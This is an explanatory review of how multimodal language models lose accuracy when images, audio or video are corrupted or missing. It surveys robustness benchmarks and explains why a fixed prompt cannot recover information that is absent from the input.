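# Corrupted and Missing Inputs in Multimodal Language Models, and Whether Prompting Can Compensate

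## What counts as a corrupted or missing input, and what a prompt could restore

A multimodal language model accepts other kinds of input besides text, such as images, sound, video and sometimes tables. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, transcribe recordings or combine a patient's notes with a scan. They mostly assume that every input the task needs will arrive intact, but sometimes one is missing or damaged. For example, a doctor asks whether there is fluid on a patient's left lung and attaches a chest X-ray, but the upload fails. The model receives only the question and may well answer it anyway. How good can that answer be, and would it improve if the hospital's software added a sentence to the prompt, such as a warning that no image came through?

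Failures of this kind are common enough to have their own research literature. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 354 papers and lists broken sensors, hardware limits, privacy rules, interference and failed transmissions among the causes. One of its examples is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, whose inclinometer, which measures tilt, failed after extreme temperature swings. Nobody could replace it, so NASA sent a software patch that changed how the navigation algorithms started up. Prompting is a similar but much easier attempt to work around a bad input, since it changes only the model's instructions and not the model itself.

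### How an image reaches a language model

In one of two common designs, an encoder (a neural network trained on images or sound) turns the X-ray into a series of numerical vectors. Another layer usually converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for tokens, the small units of text it processes. The model then processes image tokens and word tokens in a single sequence.

The other design is text conversion. A captioning model describes the image, a simple rule turns each table row into sentences, and the rest of the system receives only text. Tsai, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting*, convert a pet adoption site's records this way, turning each column of a row into a sentence such as "The type of pet is Dog". They argue that text conversion, with some extra training, makes a system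 more robust than encoders do.

When an image is missing, an encoder system needs something in place of the image tokens. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual substitutes: a masking token, a stream of zeros, or a "null" vector learned in training. A text-conversion system can simply leave out the paragraph describing the image, since language models handle prompts of any length. Encoder systems may have the advantage when an image is damaged, because an encoder turns a blurred X-ray into unusual tokens that preserve some trace of the blur. A captioning model can turn the same X-ray into a fluent but wrong sentence, with no sign in the text that the image was blurred.

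### Corrupted and missing inputs

A corrupted input reaches the model damaged, for example by noise or blur on an image, compression, or dropped words in a text, while a missing input never reaches the model, although the task is supposed to include it. Sui and colleagues write a complete example with M inputs as x = (x₁, …, x_M) and replace each missing input with the null symbol ⊥. If at least one input is present, there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations of present and missing inputs. A text and an image give three (both, text only, image only), three inputs give seven, and five give 31.

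The line between corrupted and missing inputs is partly a convention. Tsai and colleagues delete up to 90% of a table's columns and count the result as noise, whereas deleting the whole table counts as a missing input. An image of pure static is technically not missing, but it contains no information about the lung. It does still show that somebody sent an image, which a model could in principle use.

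Corrupting all of a model's inputs at once can do much more damage than corrupting one, because inputs overlap. If the notes mention the fluid that the X-ray shows, losing either one may do little harm. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (Tsai, 2025), a dissertation, reports tests on datasets with three inputs each. Corrupting a single input lowered the score by 0.003 to 0.012, while corrupting all three lowered it by 0.070. The three single losses would add up to at most 0.036, so the joint loss was about twice what the single tests would suggest. A system that passes every one-input test can still do badly when a network fault corrupts all its inputs together.

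Average scores also depend on the missing rate, the share of examples that lack the input. Suppose a system scores 80 with the image and 50 without it. If 30% of the test examples lack their image, the average is 71, which looks like a mild loss even though the system still scores 50 on those examples. Comparing results at different missing rates therefore requires scoring the complete and incomplete examples separately. Sui and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the image from every test example, a missing rate of 100%. They also point out that many existing remedies come from an easier setting, with more than two inputs and only some examples incomplete, where the remaining inputs can stand in for the lost one.

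Inputs can also be missing from the training data, but that is a different problem with its own remedies, since prompting is used on a model that has already been trained.

### The MultiBench tests

Much of the later work takes its tests from *MultiBench* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 15 datasets that predates today's multimodal language models. *MultiBench* trains models on clean data and damages only the test data, in steps from 0 (no noise) to 1 (complete noise). Some tests damage one input in a way typical of it: letters change to their neighbours on the keyboard, images are speckled or rotated by 20 to 40 degrees, recordings lose stretches of time, and tables lose cells. Others drop a whole modality with probability p or damage several inputs together, for example by cutting the same few seconds out of video, sound and transcript. *MultiBench* generally omits these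 joint tests for pairs of image and text, which share no timeline, and this is unfortunate because most current systems take in that pair.

Liang and colleagues score the results in two ways. Relative robustness adds up the differences between a model's accuracy and a simple baseline's at every noise level, giving the area between their accuracy curves. Effective robustness does the same after shifting the baseline's curve so that both start from the same clean accuracy. The two measures can disagree. In an example the paper borrows, one model falls from 0.80 to 0.75 under noise and another from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is still slightly more accurate on noisy data, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

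### Measuring what goes and what comes back

Areas between curves are hard to compare across papers, and few authors publish the numbers needed to compute them. Simpler ratios are usually enough. In a hypothetical multiple-choice test with four options, where random guessing scores 25, a model scores 80 with the complete input, 50 without the image, and 56 without the image but with a better prompt.

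| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retained share | 50 ÷ 80 | 62.5% |
| Retained share, corrected for chance | (50 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) | 45% |
| Recovered share | (56 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) | 20% |

The retained share is the easiest measure to compute, but it gives the most favorable result. A model that guessed blindly on this test would still "retain" 31% of its score. Correcting for this requires knowing the chance score, which is obvious for multiple-choice accuracy but less so for F1, the measure Sui and colleagues report. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cases that are flagged). With two equally common classes, a system that always answers yes gets an F1 of about 67 for the yes class. A fall from 82 to 71 on such a test would therefore be far more serious than the retained share suggests.

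Names can also be misleading. In the results of Tsai and colleagues, a column headed "Drop" gives the retained share. It shows 0.900 for a case that their text correctly describes as a 10% drop.

The recovered share is the most direct measure of what a prompt can restore, but it too has weaknesses. It becomes meaningless when the loss is tiny. One of the models that Sui and colleagues tested lost 0.08 points without the image, so a remedy that gained 0.08 points by luck would have "recovered" 100%. The recovered share also misleads if the new prompt improves answers on complete inputs. Suppose the prompt also lifts the complete score from 80 to 86. The six points it added without the image then look like a general improvement, and there is no reason to credit the prompt with making up for the missing image. A fair test therefore runs the new prompt on complete inputs too, which experimenters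 do not always do.

### Three things people call "without retraining"

Several remedies come with the claim that they need no retraining. The claim covers at least three different arrangements.

Prompting in the strict sense means changing the text given to a finished model and looking at the output, without training anything. A hospital that rents a commercial model and has no access to its weights (the numbers that training sets) can do nothing more than this.

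In a looser sense, the language model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, while another part of the system learns from labelled examples. In *Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2023) train only a small set of added vectors, with less than 1% as many parameters as the whole model. In the system of Tsai and colleagues, frozen large language models write and summarise the descriptions, but the separate network that makes the final prediction needs training. The robust version takes up to ten times as many training iterations as the ordinary one.

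The loosest sense is that a new case needs no further training. Tsai's dissertation lists "zero retraining" among the advantages of text conversion, meaning that once the downstream model has been trained to fit the prompts, new kinds or combinations of input require no more training. This spares an engineer who keeps adding sensors from retraining the model each time, but it isn't evidence that a prompt alone can make up for a missing input, because the model still had to be trained earlier.

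### Three things people call a prompt

The word "prompt" is also ambiguous. A written prompt is an instruction in ordinary words, added when the model is used, such as "No image arrived. Answer from the notes alone, and say so if they are not enough."

A learned prompt is a set of numerical vectors that training adjusts while the model's own weights stay fixed. According to *Deep Correlated Prompting for Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities* (2024), the method that introduced the idea for missing inputs keeps one set of vectors for each combination of available inputs, so three sets for text and image. For each example, the system checks what is missing and places the matching set in front of both the input and the intermediate results inside the model. This requires labelled examples of each combination and access to the model's internals. Because learned prompts depend on this small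 amount of training, their good results are no reason to expect the same from a well-worded written prompt.

Tsai and colleagues use "adversarial prompting" for a way of making training data, though in most of the literature it means attacking a model, for example by hiding instructions in its input or getting it to break its safety rules. They instruct a language model to rewrite an example so that it misleads, by adding noise, dropping facts or shuffling the order, and then train the predicting network on the rewritten versions. The instruction includes the correct label because the rewriter has to steer the text away from that label, so the procedure cannot run on a new patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

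### The limit on recovery

In the failed upload example, the hospital adds the same sentence to the prompt for every patient whose X-ray is missing. That sentence contains no information about this particular patient's lungs, which limits what it can do.

Write T for the text that remains and Y for the correct answer. For any given text, one answer is the most probable, given everything that the text implies. A perfect reader of the text would always choose that answer, and the reader's accuracy would be

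A* = E[ max over y of P(Y = y | T) ],

the average, over all cases, of the probability of the best guess. Now add a fixed prompt p. Because p is the same for every case, it does not shift the odds in any of them: P(Y = y | T, p) = P(Y = y | T), and A* stays where it was. A language model with a prompt is one particular rule for getting from T to an answer, and no rule beats the best one. Information theory has a general form of the argument, the data-processing inequality, according to which no processing of a signal can add information about its source.

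Suppose a perfect reader with only the text would get 70% of the cases right, lucky guesses included, and the model gets 60% right. Then a prompt can add at most 10 percentage points. That gain is worth having, and a prompt might well achieve part of it by making the model read the notes more carefully or by keeping it from inventing an X-ray. A fixed prompt may also contain useful facts, such as how common fluid on the lung is in this clinic. The perfect reader already knows such general facts about patients, so they can bring the model closer to 70% but not above it.

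The limit also changes how to interpret the recovered share. In the invented test above, the prompt recovered six of the 30 lost points. If a perfect reader of the text would score 62, at most 12 points were recoverable, and the prompt recovered half of them.

The ceiling applies to the average over the whole population of cases, so a model can score above it on a short test by luck, or because the test questions and their answers were in its training data. Corrupted inputs also have a higher ceiling than missing ones, because the model still has the damaged image. A rotated X-ray has lost almost no information, so a written hint that the image is on its side could in theory restore the whole score, if the model can use the hint. Heavy blur destroys detail that no prompt can restore.

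Nobody can compute the ceiling A* for a real task, but a lower bound on it shows at least how much room a model has to improve. Sui and colleagues compared three arrangements: a model trained and tested on text and images, the same model tested with every image removed, and a matched model trained and tested on text alone. The text-only model's score is a lower bound on A* because it was achieved without images. They report F1 scores for BLIP-2, a 2023 vision-language model, on three two-class tests: SNLI-VE, which asks whether a sentence follows from a picture; IU-XRay, a medical set with X-rays; and Hateful Memes, which asks whether a meme is hateful.

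| Test | Complete input | Image removed | Trained on text only | Total loss | Part of the loss that the text-only model avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE | 81.72 | 70.64 | 77.51 | 11.08 | 6.87 (62%) |
| IU-XRay | 81.74 | 78.00 | 79.38 | 3.74 | 1.38 (37%) |
| Hateful Memes | 68.85 | 66.21 | 66.58 | 2.64 | 0.37 (14%) |

On SNLI-VE, well over half of the performance loss was unrelated to missing information. The text contained the answer, but a model trained on images and text together used the text less well than one trained on text alone. The text-only model did better in all 27 combinations of model and dataset that Sui and colleagues tried, though on Hateful Memes the difference for BLIP-2 is within the variation between runs. They suggest that joint training makes a model's processing of text depend on the image. Their evidence is a strong correlation between changes in the weights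 and the size of the performance loss, which does not establish a cause.

These percentages are minimums, since a better reader of the text might score higher. They also don't show that a prompt would recover the lost points. Sui and colleagues ran BLIP-2 with a classifier attached, so there were no written instructions to improve. They tested only classification, and they didn't test much larger models. The large models of 2026 were trained on vast amounts of plain text and may make better use of the text input when the image is missing, but that is a guess until somebody runs the same three-way comparison on them.

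On SNLI-VE, a system can judge surprisingly well whether a sentence fits a picture without seeing the picture. Part of the reason may be that the wording of the sentences gives the answer away, a concern that Sui and colleagues acknowledge and try to control for. When a test has this flaw, the ceiling on what a prompt can restore is higher than it is in a clinic, so a prompt that does well on the test may help less there.

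### Training and retrieval under the same limit

The limit applies to training as well as prompting. Training changes the rule by which the model gets from the text to an answer, but the formula for A* covers every rule, however it was found. Once training ends, the weights are the same for every patient, just as the fixed prompt was, and they contain nothing about the X-ray that failed to upload this morning. Training may still get much closer to the limit than prompting does, which is a good reason to train.

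As a comparison, Sui and colleagues retrained three models on a mix of complete examples and examples without images. On SNLI-VE without the image, one model's score rose from 66.35 to 79.92, compared with 81.85 for the matching text-only model. Another rose from 74.15 to 76.31, compared with 76.52, and BLIP-2 rose from 70.64 to 75.05, compared with 77.51. The retrained scores are the original scores plus the published gains. Retraining recovered much of the avoidable loss, but all three models still scored below their text-only counterparts.

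Retrieval adds new material for each patient. Wu and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to search a database for the examples most similar to the incomplete one, then copy or average their images into the gap. Because the X-ray is missing, the search can use only the notes, so it finds X-rays of people with similar notes. These show what such patients' lungs tend to look like, which can help a model that lacked that information and move its score towards A*. But they cannot show whether this patient has fluid on the left side. An image that a generative model draws from the notes has the same defect, however sharp it looks. So does a confident description of an X-ray that nobody supplied, which Asadi and colleagues (2026) call a mirage.

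Wu and colleagues point out that retrieval methods which fill in a missing input from an example with the same label work only in training, because the label is unknown when the model is used. Nearest-neighbour search does work on new cases, but it needs considerable computing and memory, and it works less well when some kinds of case are rare in the database.

Retrieval can raise the ceiling when it finds information about the same case. When a video loses frames in transmission, one remedy in the survey by Wu and colleagues is to repeat earlier frames, which show the same face a moment before. For the doctor, the equivalent is last week's X-ray of the same patient, or a radiologist's report on today's X-ray that was filed separately. Either one is a new input, so A* has to be recalculated with it included. A* also has to be recalculated if a prompt makes the model ask for the X-ray again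 and someone sends it.

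## How much accuracy models lose when inputs are corrupted

A damaged image still contains some information about the scene, so damaging an image should reduce a model's accuracy less than removing it. Published losses range from zero to 66 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from the questions, many of which can be answered from a rough look at the image or without it. Definitions of severe damage also differ between studies.

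Early benchmarks provide limited evidence of how much accuracy models lose. *ChEF* (2023) damaged images and text together. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) measured how closely a model's outputs on damaged and clean inputs matched, but matching outputs can both be wrong. R-Bench (2024) supplies damaged images without clean versions, as *CLEAR* (2026) points out, so it can show only the difference between light and heavy damage, not the total loss. According to *Robust-R1* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.641 on R-Bench's multiple-choice questions at low damage and 0.573 at high damage, while its score on open questions was nearly the same at both levels (0.487 and 0.490).

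### Images

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 kinds of image corruption. It applied 42 of them at low, mid and high severity, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, were either on or off, for 133 settings in total. The main results cover nine models that answered directly, without reasoning first. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level problems with ten answer options. With clean images, the nine models averaged 88.2% accuracy on MMBench and 36.0% on MMMU-Pro.

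Each model lost an average of 1.7 to 3.5 points on MMBench across all 133 settings, but 26 to 34 points in the worst single setting. The table gives the loss in points for two of the model families.

| Damage (MMBench) | Qwen3-VL: low | mid | high | InternVL3.5: low | mid | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
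| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The most harmful corruptions by far were upsampling, which enlarges an image by calculating new pixels between the old ones, and elastic distortion, which warps it as if it were printed on rubber. Heavy JPEG compression did almost no harm. Fog, rain and snow were rarely among the most damaging settings.

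Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is the encoder, which cuts an image into small patches. Warping and resampling change the patterns inside the patches, whereas darkening or compression leaves shapes where they were. They did not test this explanation. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work that explains the effect of blur in a similar way: image encoders rely heavily on texture, and blur removes the fine detail that makes up texture. As damage increases, an encoder's vectors for different images also become more alike, so the language model has less information to distinguish them.

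If corruption removes fine detail first, questions about printed text should lose accuracy before questions about the general scene. *Res-Bench* (2025) notes that early models shrank every image to a low, fixed resolution, which distorted the detail needed to read text. The MMBench results support the idea only in part. Questions about structured images with text, such as diagrams, lost 4.8 points on average, one of the five largest drops of any category. But questions about image style lost even more, 5.3 points, even though style is usually visible at a glance.

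Some of the measured losses come from the scoring rather than from model errors. Inverting the colors lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points and mirroring the image lowered them by 6.9, but the benchmark still counts the original answer as correct after these changes. Inversion turns a red car cyan, and mirroring swaps left and right and reverses any lettering. Glass blur, which scrambles neighboring pixels, lowered scores more at the low setting than at the high one. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that damage which looks mild to people can be hard for models. It might also mean that the severity scale for glass blur is badly calibrated.

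The accuracy lost to noise depends heavily on the noise's strength. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connected an image encoder to a frozen GLM-5.3, a 2026 large language model, and added random noise to the images of MMMU-Pro. Strengths from 0.02 to 0.10 caused no measurable loss. In a separate series of runs with wider margins of error, accuracy fell from 61.1% at strength 0.10 to 55.6% at 0.25, 51.7% at 0.50 and 41.7% at 1.00. In a fuller test of the strongest noise, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 41.3%. Papers that test different strengths on the same model could therefore correctly report anything from no measurable loss to a loss of 21 points.

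### Sound

Researchers usually measure noise in a recording as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 0 dB the noise is as powerful as the signal, and at −10 dB it is ten times as powerful. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added white noise at five levels from 20 dB down to −20 dB. Both models tested, Audio Flamingo 3 and a Qwen2.5 model, stayed accurate down to 0 dB, but their accuracy dropped severely below that. In *EchoDistill* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.6% on clean audio and 59.3% on noisy audio, so it kept 77% of its clean-audio accuracy. At least some of that paper's tests used −10 dB, well below the point where accuracy began to fall steeply in the earlier study.

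White noise is also a rather artificial test because it is a steady hiss. *RSA-Bench* (2026) mixed one to four real noise sources into each recording and found the largest losses in tasks that need precise reasoning about meaning. In the spoken-conversation tests of *VCB Bench* (2025), echo and an unstable signal lowered scores more than outdoor sounds or public announcements did. Echo cut the score of one model, Step-Audio 2 mini, from 76 to 38. Echo is probably so harmful because it is a delayed copy of the same voice, which is harder to separate from the speech than the noise of a passing truck.

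*BLAB* (2025) found that models that earlier work had called robust on short noisy clips were less robust on long recordings.

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built SCEval, a set of 273 multiple-choice questions that each come with text, sound and either a picture or a video. They tested 14 models on it, damaging the inputs in 14 ways at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2% on clean inputs. At severity 70, it lost 5.3 points when segments of the sound were removed and 3.5 when they were muted. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 68.4% on clean inputs and lost 9.9 and 7.1 points at the same severity. Distorting the sound at that severity did little harm, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained two points.

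That gain may come from how the benchmark was filtered. Human annotators rejected the damaged pictures and recordings they could no longer make sense of, about a fifth of them. The scores on damaged inputs cover only the versions that passed, while the clean score covers all 273 questions, so the two can be based on slightly different sets of questions. The filter also excludes from SCEval the worst damage a real recording might suffer.

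### Video

*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) reports several general models' scores on clean and damaged inputs. The score for damaged inputs is an average over five kinds of damage, including motion blur, glare and occlusion (objects blocking part of the view).

| Model | Clean | Damaged | Loss in points | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3 | 38.1 | 6.2 | 86% |
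| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 32.2 | 5.2 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 33.4 | 26.5 | 6.9 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.9 | 17.5 | 9.4 | 65% |

Occlusion reduced accuracy more than any other corruption in all four models. Blocking the view probably does so much harm because the videos show city scenes and indoor spaces, and many of the questions are about where things are.

In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of 14 models on 9,800 video questions. They measured the resist rate, which is the share of a model's correct answers that stay correct after the input is corrupted. On questions answerable from the video itself, GPT-5.1 kept 94% of its correct answers under compression, 80% under noise and 85% under motion blur. Gemini 3 Flash kept 94%, 86% and 89%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80%, 73% and 64%.

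The resist rate doesn't count wrong answers that become right, so it gives only an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. GPT-5.1 answered 68.7% of the clean questions correctly and kept 80% of those answers under noise, so it still had at least 55% right and lost at most 13.7 points. The compression figures also need some caution, because each model's figure is identical to three decimals on two different sets of questions. That match holds for all 14 models and suggests either one pooled measurement or a copying error. Yang and colleagues showed three annotators 200 videos with each kind of damage, and the annotators found at least 98.5% of them still answerable, so the lost answers were recoverable in principle.

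Models often lose surprisingly little accuracy when whole frames are missing. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) randomly dropped or reordered frames in 200 videos. The Gemini 1.5 models lost no accuracy, and a small open model gained 3.2 points. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) ran a harder test, dropping three quarters of the frames from only the part of the video that contains the answer. EVA lost 5.7 points and Video-R1 lost 1.7. With 300 questions, neither loss is distinguishable from zero, though EVA's could be as large as 11.6 points.

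Neighboring frames mostly show the same thing, which would explain these results. When frames don't repeat each other, the losses can be very large. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) masked part of each frame so that the whole scene could still be pieced together from several frames. People kept 97% of their accuracy on one of the two tests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8% and GPT-5-nano's from 57% to 19%. Masking also multiplied the number of frames, so the longer input may have caused part of the drop.

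### When damage does more harm than absence

An encoder turns a badly damaged image into tokens just as it does a clean one. The language model may then base its answer on misleading evidence, whereas a missing image would give it none. Several studies bear on this, but most provide weaker evidence than they appear to.

Saxena and colleagues divide the loss from damage by the accuracy that the image had added in the first place:

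relative corruption error = (clean score − damaged score) ÷ (clean score − score without the image).

When damage to an image removes more than 100% of the accuracy the image added, the model does worse with the damaged image than with no image. This happened in two settings for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, which Saxena and colleagues call truly adversarial. But the image had added only 7.1 points for this model, and the damage removed 7.4. The 0.3-point difference is one or two questions out of 532.

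In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on DriveBench, a benchmark of driving scenes with 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They used clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage, and fully black images. On multiple-choice questions about how a nearby car or pedestrian is moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images, 59.5% with black images and 50.0% with simulated camera crashes. Qwen2-VL-72B instead did worse with black images (23.5%) than with camera crashes (39.0%). The encoder still turns a black image into tokens, so a black image is not quite equivalent to a missing input.

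*Beneath the Scores* compared dropping frames with replacing them more directly. Replacing three quarters of the relevant frames with frames from elsewhere in the same video, while keeping the original timestamps, lowered EVA's accuracy by 6.7 points and Video-R1's by 4.3. Dropping the frames lowered accuracy less, by 5.7 points for EVA and 1.7 for Video-R1, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

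The most consistent result comes from Kang and colleagues, who added heavy noise to the images and damaged the text either lightly or heavily. All 14 models scored lower with the lightly damaged text than with the heavily damaged text. One possible explanation is that a half-legible sentence still steers a model towards a particular answer, while the model ignores an illegible one. They warn that the comparison does not establish why this happens.

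### Damage to several inputs at once

In Tsai's dissertation, corrupting all three inputs together lowered accuracy by about twice the sum of the losses from corrupting each one separately. SCEval shows no sign of this effect. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 73.6% on clean inputs, 67.4% with two inputs corrupted and 64.8% with all three corrupted. Corrupting only the text, by dropping words at severity 70, lowered its score just as much, to 64.1%. The single and joint tests may have used different severities, so the comparison is only rough.

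Kang and colleagues conclude that when several inputs are corrupted together, the loss in accuracy depends on the model and on which inputs are corrupted, and that the number of corrupted inputs does not predict it. Across their 14 models, corrupting text and images together reduced accuracy more consistently than corrupting any other pair.

The disagreement with Tsai may arise because systems differ in how much they rely on each input. Overlap between the inputs would explain Tsai's result, but if a model relies mostly on one input, damage to the others adds little. *Listening without Looking* (2025) describes an extreme case, LAVCap, which writes captions from sound and images. It often produced similar captions when the images were blank or noisy, but entirely different ones when the sound was corrupted. For such a system, whether the sound is intact matters more than the total amount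 of damage.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models sometimes retain more of their accuracy. In the table above, Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept 79% of its video score, while the 7B version kept 65%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL also kept more of their correct answers than the smaller ones, averaged over the three kinds of visual damage.

The effect of model size is less clear in the image tests. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL lost an average of 1.9 points at 4B, 2.5 at 8B and 1.7 at 30B. On MMMU-Pro, the 30B model lost the most, about 2.1 points, while the 4B model gained half a point. The 30B model had more to lose, because a clean image added 17.0 points to its score and only 7.1 to the 4B model's. The difference in losses therefore doesn't show that the 4B model is better at reading images.

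Nor do newer models reliably lose less. SCEval includes some of the most recent models in any of these tests, and its noise results are mixed:

| Model | Clean score | Loss from heavy image noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 71.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4 | 9.6 |

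The accuracy losses of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only about five questions out of 273, which is too few to mean much, but there is no sign of steady progress either. Gemini 3.1 Pro still has the highest score under noise because its clean score was higher. For somebody choosing a model, the score under noise may matter more than the size of the loss.

Speech recognition results look more encouraging. *AHELM* (2025) reports word error rates (roughly, the number of wrong, missing or added words for each word spoken) on a speech robustness test. The rate was 0.498 for the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.214 for the second, 0.178 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.077 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because these rates cover only difficult speech, the improvement could reflect better transcription in general rather than better resistance to noise. The trend also has exceptions, such as the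 cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, whose rate of 0.049 was lower than all of these.

Many newer models also reason in writing before they answer, and a prompt can ask older ones to do the same. Corruption benchmarks rarely test a change of prompt, but Saxena and colleagues did so by asking two Qwen3-VL models to reason step by step. The scores on corrupted inputs below are averages over all 133 settings, and those for direct answers are calculated from the published ratios.

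| Model and test | Clean: direct | Clean: step by step | Damaged: direct | Damaged: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMMU-Pro | 35.2 | 42.0 | 34.7 | 38.9 |
| 4B, MMMU-Pro | 31.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 30.8 |
| 8B, MMBench | 90.2 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 86.4 |
| 4B, MMBench | 88.4 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 84.4 |

The prompt clearly helped only the 8B model on MMMU-Pro, where it added 6.8 points with clean images and 4.2 with damaged ones. The accuracy gap between clean and damaged images grew with the prompt in all four rows. Reasoning helped with some hard problems but did not make up for a damaged image. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

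### What small average losses hide

An average over all questions includes many that a model can answer from the wording alone, and damaging the image can hardly lower accuracy on those. The table shows how much this matters on the two tests used by Saxena and colleagues. Its figures are averages over their nine models, with images damaged by high-severity upsampling.

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
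| Clean image | 88.2 | 36.0 |
| Damaged image | 57.5 | 27.3 |
| No image | 41.5 | 24.1 |
| Retained share | 65% | 76% |
| Part of the image's contribution lost | 66% | 73% |

On MMMU-Pro, a clean image added only 11.9 points of accuracy, and upsampling removed 8.7 of them. Among the questions where the image made a difference, the damage was at least as bad as on MMBench, even though overall accuracy fell by fewer points and by a smaller share on MMMU-Pro.

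The net loss in accuracy also understates how many right answers become wrong. Mild glass blur lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMBench score by 8.2 points, but 11.7% of its answers went from right to wrong. Wrong answers that became right, presumably mostly by luck, made up the difference. The 11.7% figure is more relevant to a user who relies on one particular answer.

DriveBench has the most misleading averages, because they make GPT-4o look far more robust to fog than people are. On questions about moving objects, people scored 93.3% with clean images and 33.3% in fog, which is what guessing among three options would give. The human scores move in steps of one fifteenth, so they probably rest on very few questions, but a drop of 60 points is hard to put down to chance. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images, 61.0% in fog and 59.5% with a black image, so its accuracy on these questions did not depend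 on the image.

Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy depended on the images. It scored 60.0% with clean images and stayed within two points of that in snow and rain, but fell to 39.0% with crashed cameras and 29.5% with lost frames. An average over the 15 kinds of damage would mix these failures with the many conditions that did no harm. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scored exactly 50.0% on clean images, black images and every kind of damage. Xie and colleagues found that its answer was "Going ahead" whatever the image showed.

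## The view that converting every input to text makes a system robust

When every input is converted to text, a missing photograph needs no placeholder, since the language model receives a shorter text. Supporters add that the model can detect when a caption and a table contain the same fact, and use one to repair the other. People can also read the text at every stage to find where an error occurred, which is much harder with numerical vectors.

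Tsai and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in their AAAI 2025 paper, and Tsai's 2025 dissertation adds many more tests. The same group introduced the underlying system, TAMML, in *Text-centric Alignment for Multi-Modality Learning* (2024). The models tested date from 2022 to 2024. All three works share authors and datasets, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### From a pet listing to a prediction

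The main test uses listings from PetFinder, a Malaysian pet adoption site. Each listing has a photograph, a table of basic facts and a written profile, and the system has to predict how quickly somebody will adopt the animal.

The system first converts every input to text. GPT-4-Vision, an OpenAI model from 2023, describes the photograph, a simple rule turns each table cell into a sentence, and the profile stays as it is. A language model, by default the open model Mixtral 8x7B, then merges the texts into a summary. To keep the style constant, Tsai and colleagues have the model write some summaries from detailed instructions, and then they put one of them in the prompt as an example for all later listings.

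The language model also makes its own prediction and explains it step by step, using background knowledge about pets and the people who adopt them. For one old dog, it predicted a wait of more than three months because puppies usually find homes sooner. A separate network, a classifier trained on listings with known outcomes, then uses the summary and this explanation to make the final prediction.

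Most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting the converted text. Tsai added the steps one at a time, using GPT-3.5, and tested the classifier on kinds of input it had not seen in training. Accuracy was 0.277 with plain conversion, 0.321 with summaries, 0.334 with reasoning and 0.355 with a further step that translates one kind of input into the style of another. Plain conversion did worse than the best rival method, which scored 0.289 without converting inputs to text. Tsai attributes this to the tables, which become mechanical sentences that read very differently from ordinary prose.

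### Captions that lose detail

A known weakness of text conversion is that captioning models tend to write the same or similar sentences about different images. Two photos of brown dogs on tiled floors may get nearly the same caption, in which case the classifier cannot tell them apart. Tsai and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which vision-language models deteriorated when trained only on clean, machine-written captions.

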